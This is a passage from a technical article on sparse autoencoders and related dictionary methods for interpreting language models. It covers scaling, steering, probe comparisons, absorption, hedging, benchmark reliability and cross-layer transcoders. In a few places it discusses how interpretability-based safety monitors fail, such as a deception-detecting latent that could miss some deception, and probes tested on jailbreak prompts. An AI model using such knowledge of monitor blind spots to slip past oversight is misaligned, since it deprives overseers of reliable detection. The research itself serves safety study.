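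They also tested whether latents affect behavior, using sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Bob" replaced by a different name, then copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original one. Changing a few latents moved the model's prediction further towards the new name than changing the same number of principal components, the directions that capture the most variation. This is good evidence that at least some latents in a deeper model take part in its computation.

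The reconstructions were poor, however. Replacing the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this single replacement made its predictions much less accurate. The method worked even less well on neurons. Except in early layers, when a dictionary had twice as many latents as neurons, often fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. That left fewer working latents than neurons, although the method was meant to find more features than neurons.

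Two further results make it harder to treat the latents as the model's true features. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions were about as readable as larger ones, so readability alone does not show that features are in superposition. Accuracy and sparsity also traded off smoothly as Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty. Anthropic's information measure had identified the true number of features in artificial data, but Cunningham and colleagues found no such special point in their curves. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations.

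In October 2023, nobody knew whether the method would work on a large model, or how much it would cost. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 latents per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it might cost more than training the language model.

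## Dictionaries for large language models

The estimate of 20 billion parameters for a single layer comes from multiplying a million latents by 20,000 weights each, 10,000 in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder. Rare features also require more training data, because an SAE needs many examples of a feature to learn it. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times in the 8-billion-token sample used for the one-layer dictionaries.

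Even shuffling the data was difficult. Researchers have to shuffle the activations because an SAE may otherwise learn patterns that depend on their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* reports that the one-layer project had already accumulated 100 terabytes of activations, and that shuffling this much data took days. The team solved this by shuffling in several passes, each of which divides the job into pieces a hundred times smaller.

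### The middle of Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The paper does not disclose the model's size.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* studied the residual stream halfway through the model instead of a layer of neurons. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so each latent needs fewer weights. The researchers also suspected that large models often spread a feature over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream may contain the whole feature, unless later layers add to it. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

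The team trained three dictionaries:

| Latents | Share that were dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a working latent for a very rare concept could also count as dead. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

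Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller SAEs to plan their largest run. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. With the best split between the two, the training loss fell as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Researchers can use these scaling laws to get a low loss from a given amount of compute, but the loss only measures reconstruction and sparsity. Templeton and colleagues write that they don't know how to trade one against the other, or how they would recognize a good choice.

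### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The best-known latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It fires on mentions of the bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and several other languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. It fires more weakly on similar bridges and other monuments. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 of the activating passages and judged that all those with strong activations fitted the description.

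It is harder to check that the latent fires *whenever* the bridge comes up, because nobody has an unbiased sample of text about a concept. Templeton and colleagues tested the latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it was the most active latent in the dictionary each time.

Anthropic tested the latent's effect on behavior by fixing it at ten times its highest observed activation while the model wrote its answers, a method called steering. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it has none. Anthropic reports that the steered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model in the way its label suggests. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the test shows little about how much the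 latent matters in normal use.

Other latents were much more abstract than any in the one-layer model. One fired on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other errors in code. When the researchers held this latent at three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they held it at a large negative value, the model gave the output that a buggy program would have produced without the bug.

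In the one-layer model, every latent fed directly into the prediction of the next token, but some of Sonnet's latents look more like intermediate steps. Researchers gave Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", switched off each active latent in turn, and measured how much less the model favored "sad" over "happy". Of the two most important latents, one responded to people wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness. The sadness latent was active at "John feels", so the model had already inferred an emotion that the text didn't mention. Unlike the steering experiments, this test used the latents' normal activations.

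Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were clear or interesting. They also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict the activations of each on new text. Its predictions were considerably better for the latents. In a random sample of latents, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so most latents were not simply copies of neurons. However, descriptions of latents had also scored well in the one-layer model with shuffled weights, so the tests that changed the model's behavior are stronger evidence than the scores.

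### Which concepts get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and found that whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept if the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. Finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require roughly a billion live latents.

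A concept without its own latent may still be in the reconstruction. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. But anyone searching the dictionary for a rare concept could easily miss it.

If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, a dictionary a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as much data and 10,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably missing the great majority of Sonnet's features. Finding all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet took.

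### TopK and GPT-4

Two weeks later, OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained it on residual stream activations from five sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens.

They dropped the penalty on active latents and used a rule called TopK instead:

f = TopK(A(x − c))

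TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. If k is 2, latents of 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Researchers can therefore choose the number of active latents directly. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, with no penalty that would make the SAE underestimate the values of the active latents. With the same number of active latents, TopK gave better reconstructions than the standard ReLU method, and its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

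Gao and colleagues also had far fewer dead latents. In their tests, up to 90 per cent of latents died without countermeasures, but only 7 per cent of the 16 million did. They started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder, and added a loss term that trained dead latents to predict whatever the live ones had failed to reconstruct, so that training could still adjust them.

The data needed to finish training grew more slowly than the number of latents n, in proportion to n^0.65 for GPT-4. A hundred times as many latents would take about 20 times as much data and 2,000 times as much compute, less than the 10,000 times above. Gao and colleagues point out that this slower growth can't continue forever, because each latent would get less and less data to learn from. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

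Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised its loss to that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. The SAE scored 98.2 per cent on the measure from the one-layer work, but that measure scores poor reconstructions too highly. The comparison with training compute gives a much better idea of how much the reconstruction leaves out.

Better reconstruction is not always an improvement. With unlimited latents, an SAE could give every possible activation vector its own latent and reconstruct it perfectly from that latent alone, but the resulting dictionary would reveal no structure.

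Automated descriptions also become less reliable as latents become more specific. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still scores highly, because the scoring mostly rewards predicting actual activations and hardly penalizes false positives. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that many of the latents fired with no clear pattern and that the company had no good way to check interpretations. It added that a full map of a leading model's concepts might require billions or trillions of latents.

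### Dictionaries for open models

Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, so outside researchers could not examine their activations. Google DeepMind has released dictionaries for its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each latent stays at zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold, which removes many weak activations. The release also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer's computation, and dictionaries that span several layers. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a pretrained model has a version adapted to the corresponding chat model. Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets visitors explore safety-related latents in the largest model.

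Collecting the activations has also become easier. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes adapting fast software for running language models so that it also saves their activations. In one night, the company collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Model size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to using these methods, though this doesn't establish how much of the model they explain.

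### Dark matter

The part of the activations that an SAE cannot reconstruct is often called dark matter. In Sonnet, it made up to 35 per cent of the variance. Some of this probably comes from rare concepts that a larger dictionary would include, but the GPT-4 results suggest that larger dictionaries will not remove all of it.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error with n latents, of which k are active:

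error = e^(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so adding latents can't reduce it. With 128 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 28 per cent of the variance for a dictionary of a million latents, 23 per cent for 16 million and 20 per cent for a billion. The error never falls below 18 per cent. The 20 and 18 per cent figures come from extending the curve well beyond the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained, so they are only rough guides.

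Gao and colleagues had not expected this remainder. It could be noise that the model ignores, or structure that an SAE can't express as a sum of a few directions, such as a feature that varies along a curved surface. At least some of what the GPT-4 dictionary missed was important, since the model predicted text much less well without it.

Training the same kind of SAE again from a different random seed can also produce a different dictionary, an instability that Shi and colleagues include among the documented failures of SAEs. Many latents in the one-layer model had close matches in a second transformer, which was encouraging but doesn't show that the whole dictionary is reproducible. If two dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, that gives no reason to prefer one as the account of the model's real features.

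The usual scores may not reveal the problem, because a dictionary can score well even if it has learned very few of its directions from the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions, and they scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

### Latents against simple probes

A dictionary could still be useful even if it were incomplete and somewhat arbitrary. *EIS XIII*, a 2024 critique, argued that Anthropic's work had not yet shown SAEs to be more useful than simpler methods on practical tasks.

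In the most direct test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with probes in March 2025. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect one property from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the residual stream, whereas an SAE probe uses only one or a few SAE latents.

Their task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidences in its training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital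 letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts, where it scored 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A set of about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

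Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so some of the information that helped the probes generalize was in the dark matter.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the same two approaches on a wide range of datasets and reached a similar conclusion. SAE probes seldom won, and when they did, it was mainly in cases where many of the training labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results had repeatedly misled them at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

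The evidence on steering is mixed. Smith and colleagues cite a negative result for SAEs from Wu and others, who introduced the AxBench benchmark in 2025. Templeton and colleagues had found the reverse in a few cases on Sonnet. They also tried steering with directions made by subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones, and most of these failed even where the latents worked. But they used only the handful of examples that had helped them find each latent. Latents may well be the better choice only when examples are scarce.

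### What the negative results count against

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the probing experiment did not really test SAEs. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts need not generalize better than one without that restriction. Marks argued that if a simple probe is enough for a task, the task may not need interpretability, which is a different problem from SAEs finding the wrong features.

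Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that the probing result was only one reason they had changed their minds. Several other applications had also failed, and the successes seemed narrow or contrived. He would have been content if the SAE probes had come close to the linear ones, but the large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform a linear probe, and they note that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model. Marks's objection therefore weakens the experiment as a test of whether latents are real features, but not as a test of whether SAEs are worth using for this kind of monitoring.

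The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. Another DeepMind researcher described SAEs as closer to clustering, which sorts data into useful groups, than to a method for discovering a model's true directions. Marks accepted that description and thought a rough, partial account of a model could still be valuable.

### Where SAEs have helped

SAEs have been most useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected this before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's value. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a latent that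 exposed wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they got comparable results with simpler tools.

Latents can also help remove an unwanted influence without labels for it. Marks and others took a classifier that wrongly relied on gender and switched off the latents that looked related to gender. An ordinary probe for gender would have needed examples that separated gender from the intended property. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

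Kantamneni and colleagues mention two further successes. Karvonen and others, working with few labeled examples, found that removing latents stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, more effectively than the alternatives they tried. Smith and Brinkmann used SAEs to find undesirable features in a model that had learned to predict people's preferences. Each study covers a single example, and the studies vary in how carefully they compare SAEs with other methods.

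After its negative results, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In the December talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for judging interpretability methods by measurable tasks connected to safety, and cited work on Claude Sonnet in which simple steering worked better than complex methods. The team released Gemma Scope 2 the same month, partly because other researchers were increasingly using SAEs to trace how a model carries out a multi-step computation.

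## Synthetic data as a test of sparse autoencoders

By 2024, researchers could train SAEs on the largest language models. But nobody knows these models' true features, so an SAE that learned the wrong features might still score well on reconstruction and interpretability. Several groups therefore returned to synthetic activations, where they choose the features themselves and can count how many an SAE recovers.

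Sharkey and colleagues recovered nearly all the features in such data in 2022, but later tests were harder. Some had many more features per dimension, and others included relations common in real text, where one feature may imply another or make it more likely.

### Absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so the feature "short" never occurs without the feature "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that SAEs handle such pairs badly even when the data are otherwise ideal. The researchers gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

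They then made one feature occur only when a more common one did. This produced what they call absorption, in which the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that each feature has a strength of 1 and each direction in the dictionary has length 1.

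| Input | Separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

After absorption, the "short" latent points halfway between the two features, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), so an activation of 1.41 gives (1, 1). The SAE reconstructs every input perfectly with or without absorption. The activations for "short" add up to 2 with separate latents and to 1.41 after absorption, so the penalty favors absorption. Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect, because absorption frees one latent for something else.

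Chanin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the latent that best matched each probe. In one dictionary, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every such word and no others. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to the word "short", fired instead.

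Latent 1085, the latent for "short", was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's S direction as latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing it lowered the logit of "S" relative to the other letters far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first took the S component out of the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was getting the first letter from this latent.

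The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma and some of their own for Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases where the main latent did not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominated. But first letters may be an extreme case, since a word always determines its first letter.

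Absorption is particularly worrying for monitoring. A latent that seems to detect deception could miss certain kinds of deception entirely, and inspecting the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal these misses.

### Hedging

A smaller dictionary also has a problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two features. Ideally, the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other.

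Suppose that "music" is present in 25 per cent of inputs and "jazz" in a fifth of those, and never without music. The two features have perpendicular directions, and the latent reads and writes along the same direction. The average squared error is then:

| Direction of the latent | Error for music without jazz (20% of inputs) | Error for jazz (5% of inputs) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), music only | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
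| (0.97, 0.23), some jazz mixed in | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

The mixed latent reconstructs most music slightly worse than a latent for music alone would, but it reconstructs jazz much better, and it has the lowest overall error of any direction. The trained SAE learned nearly this solution, with a jazz component about a quarter the size of the music component. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent it, because jazz never occurs without music, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often.

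Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the feature that lacks its own latent. If the features are just positively correlated, a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. In the experiments where features were only correlated, an SAE with a latent for each feature learned them correctly.

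To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no extra latents. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the amount expected for random directions.

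By this measure, hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the explanation well, but the measure counts any such movement as hedging, so it assumes the toy model is right about the cause.

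Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, and hedging gets worse as they shrink. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first 128 latents, for example, must reconstruct the activations on their own. This prevents a general latent from leaving gaps for more specific ones to fill, but the inner dictionaries are so small that they hedge.

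Chanin and colleagues found that the two errors push the encoder in opposite directions. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of its usual weight made the errors almost cancel. On Gemma, a smaller reduction in weight improved most of the benchmark scores. But the results on two related benchmarks, SCR and TPP, conflicted, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

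### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. Its 100-dimensional data had 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs. It recovered only three of the 3,200 features, counting a feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the true one. The ordinary TopK SAE, which limits active latents for each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The paper suggests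 that a strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

When the features had more realistic, unequal frequencies, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly with the wrong directions. Suppose the true feature is (1, 0), and two latents with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each fire at 0.71. Their sum is (1, 0), although neither latent represents the feature. A penalty on activations would discourage this solution, because its activations total about 1.4, compared with 1 for a single correct latent, but a limit on the number of active latents may not. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in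 Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that in an idealized case with very sparse features, some solutions have zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. They also showed that training can get stuck at worse solutions in which one latent responds to several features.

However, the data in "Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders" were very crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference changes the reading for each feature by about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 times the strength of a typical feature. Roughly 40 absent features would have higher readings than a typical active one, even if the SAE had learned the correct directions. TopK's success shows that an SAE could still learn the directions from these data, but language models may be less crowded.

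Tang and colleagues used 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and got quite different results. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all recovered about 84 per cent of the features under a stricter threshold of 0.95, while two other types recovered none. A bad result on one artificial dataset therefore does not show that a type of SAE performs badly in general.

### Random baselines on real models

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested the usual scores on real activations, by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. One baseline froze the dictionary directions at random values. Another froze the encoder weights at random values, so training could adjust only each latent's firing threshold and what the latent added to the reconstruction. A milder version let the dictionary directions move, but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or more.

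These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks, for example, whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak. Automated readability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the SAE whose directions stayed near their random start and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

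With 73,728 latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, so a test that picks the best one can give a random dictionary a high score. But no baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

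Under the mildest restriction, the SAE could still have learned a good deal about real features. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. A tighter limit of 0.95 allows only 0.31, yet it lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence than the 0.8 result that these scores are poor measures of whether a dictionary's directions are right.

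TopK had recovered nearly all the features in the simplest artificial data, but it had no special advantage here, where its random baselines were competitive with the trained version.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that readability scores also fail to distinguish trained transformers from randomly initialized ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*).

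### SynthSAEBench

Most synthetic datasets leave out relations between features or include only a few features. SynthSAEBench includes such relations and has 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, like a hierarchy from "animal" to "dog" to "golden retriever". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent, like "dog" and "bird", are never active together. Some features also tend to occur together, and the most common features are hundreds of times as frequent as the rarest. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

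Several patterns from language models appeared in these data too:

- Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although their reconstructions were poor.
- JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold, performed about as well as BatchTopK.
- Allowing more active latents caught more occurrences of each feature but caused more false alarms.
- Supervised probes, with an average F1 of 0.974, beat the latents of the best SAE, which averaged about 0.88.

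The probes' success shows that the information was in the activations and that the SAEs failed to extract it. This may help explain why linear probes also beat SAEs in practical tests on language models. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because they had labels and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features.

The new failure was in matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs' reconstructions got worse, while matching pursuit SAEs got better at reconstruction but worse at recovering the features. They were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. This shows that better reconstruction can be misleading. Bricken and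 colleagues had worried in 2023 that a powerful search might extract things the model itself doesn't use.

Even with the features fixed, results depend on how researchers train the SAEs. "Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders" ran SynthSAEBench with its own settings and a slightly different measure of recovery, and TopK SAEs ranked first of four types while Matryoshka SAEs ranked last.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

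Researchers who improve SAEs usually compare them on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether SAEBench scores stay the same when someone repeats a test, rise as an SAE trains, and match how well SAEs recover known features in the SynthSAEBench data.

SCR and TPP, the two benchmarks that had disagreed in the hedging study, did worst. SCR (spurious correlation removal) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set where every doctor is a man. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as one for nurses, and checks that classifiers for other professions still work.

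When the tests removed 500 latents, TPP and SCR scores both fell during training, which would imply that untrained SAEs were better. With the usual setting of ten latents, TPP had essentially no correlation with how well 35 SAEs had recovered the known features. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR, which makes that test hard to trust. The improvement that Chanin and colleagues had reported for reweighted Matryoshka SAEs is also less certain, because TPP was among the tests that supported it.

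The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the score by only about 0.2 per cent. It could distinguish very different SAEs, but it was less effective at distinguishing small variations of a single design. On several other tests, a different one of four such variations scored best in each of three training runs, so the result of a single run would have been mostly due to chance.

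Simple probing scores on the artificial data were also too close to the maximum to distinguish the SAEs well. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features when the probe could use 16 latents, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not compare readability or fact editing with known features, because the artificial data involve no text or language model.

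### The linear assumption

These artificial activations are all sums of a few fixed directions, which is the form that SAEs are built to assume for language model activations. An SAE's failures on the artificial data therefore can't be due to features that aren't directions. But SAE failures on language models may have different causes, including that the assumption is wrong.

The resemblance between SynthSAEBench and language models is encouraging, but other kinds of data might produce the same patterns. Researchers already knew about absorption and hedging when they designed the benchmark, and deliberately included the hierarchy and correlations that cause them. They don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated. Chanin's comparison with known features is also uncertain, because the "perfect" SAE is perfect only if features are directions.

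Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest generating data under rival assumptions, such as features that vary along curved surfaces, and checking which data make SAEs behave most like they do on language models. This would test the linear assumption, provided SAEs behave differently on each kind of data.

Researchers can avoid much of the circularity if a finding depends on something they can measure in real activations. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied why many latents never fire. If one entry of the activation vector is always near 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, a latent with a starting weight of −0.01 on that entry begins at −10, and the other entries can't make up for it. The more the average activation outweighs the variation around it, the more latents should be dead from the start. With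 γ for the ratio of the two and 100,000 test inputs, the share that can never get above zero is about

Φ(−4.26 / γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. This gives almost none for γ = 1, 20 per cent for γ = 5 and 39 per cent for γ = 15.

Simon and colleagues confirmed the formula on artificial activations with a controlled γ. They then measured γ in 454 combinations of model and layer, where its rank correlation with the share of such latents was 0.82. In AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start, for any reason, from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. The finding carried over well, but it mostly matters for protein and vision models, because they could already train SAEs without dead latents on all the language models they tested.

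## Tracing computation through many layers

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them or what later layers do with them. This mattered less in the one-layer transformer because the neurons affected the logits almost directly. In a deep model, researchers also have to explain the steps between the features and the logits.

### What depth adds

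Later layers can use earlier features to compute things that a single layer could not compute from the input. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example from addition. Suppose a unit should fire only when two numbers add up to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single layer cannot do this if attention stays the same, because the unit's input is then a contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Skip-trigrams failed for the same reason in the example with colors and sides. A deeper model can use intermediate units that each respond to certain combinations of numbers, and a later unit that collects the combinations with the same total.

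Depth also makes a model harder to analyze. Researchers have to deal with features spread over several layers and effects on the output that are no longer linear. Errors also add up, because a small error in describing one layer changes the input to the next. Where later attention heads attend depends on the output of earlier layers, so researchers have to explain those attention patterns separately.

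### Cross-layer transcoders

The Anthropic researchers behind *Circuit Tracing* dealt with some of these problems by replacing a model's MLP layers with something easier to read. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active latents from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For example, the imitation of the third MLP layer is

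a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

y₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream input to layer 3, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the activations of the latents in the first three layers. E₃ contains the encoder weights, and D₁₃ contains the weights from the latents of layer 1 to the output of layer 3. JumpReLU applies each latent's learned threshold. Training minimizes the reconstruction error across all layers plus a penalty on active latents.

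This design lets a single latent stand for a feature that the model builds up over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder represented it using only latents in the first layer. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

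However, the shorter path can hide part of the mechanism. In the version with one transcoder per layer, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer version reaches the right answer through different steps.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active and an error of 21.7 per cent.

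### The replacement model and its errors

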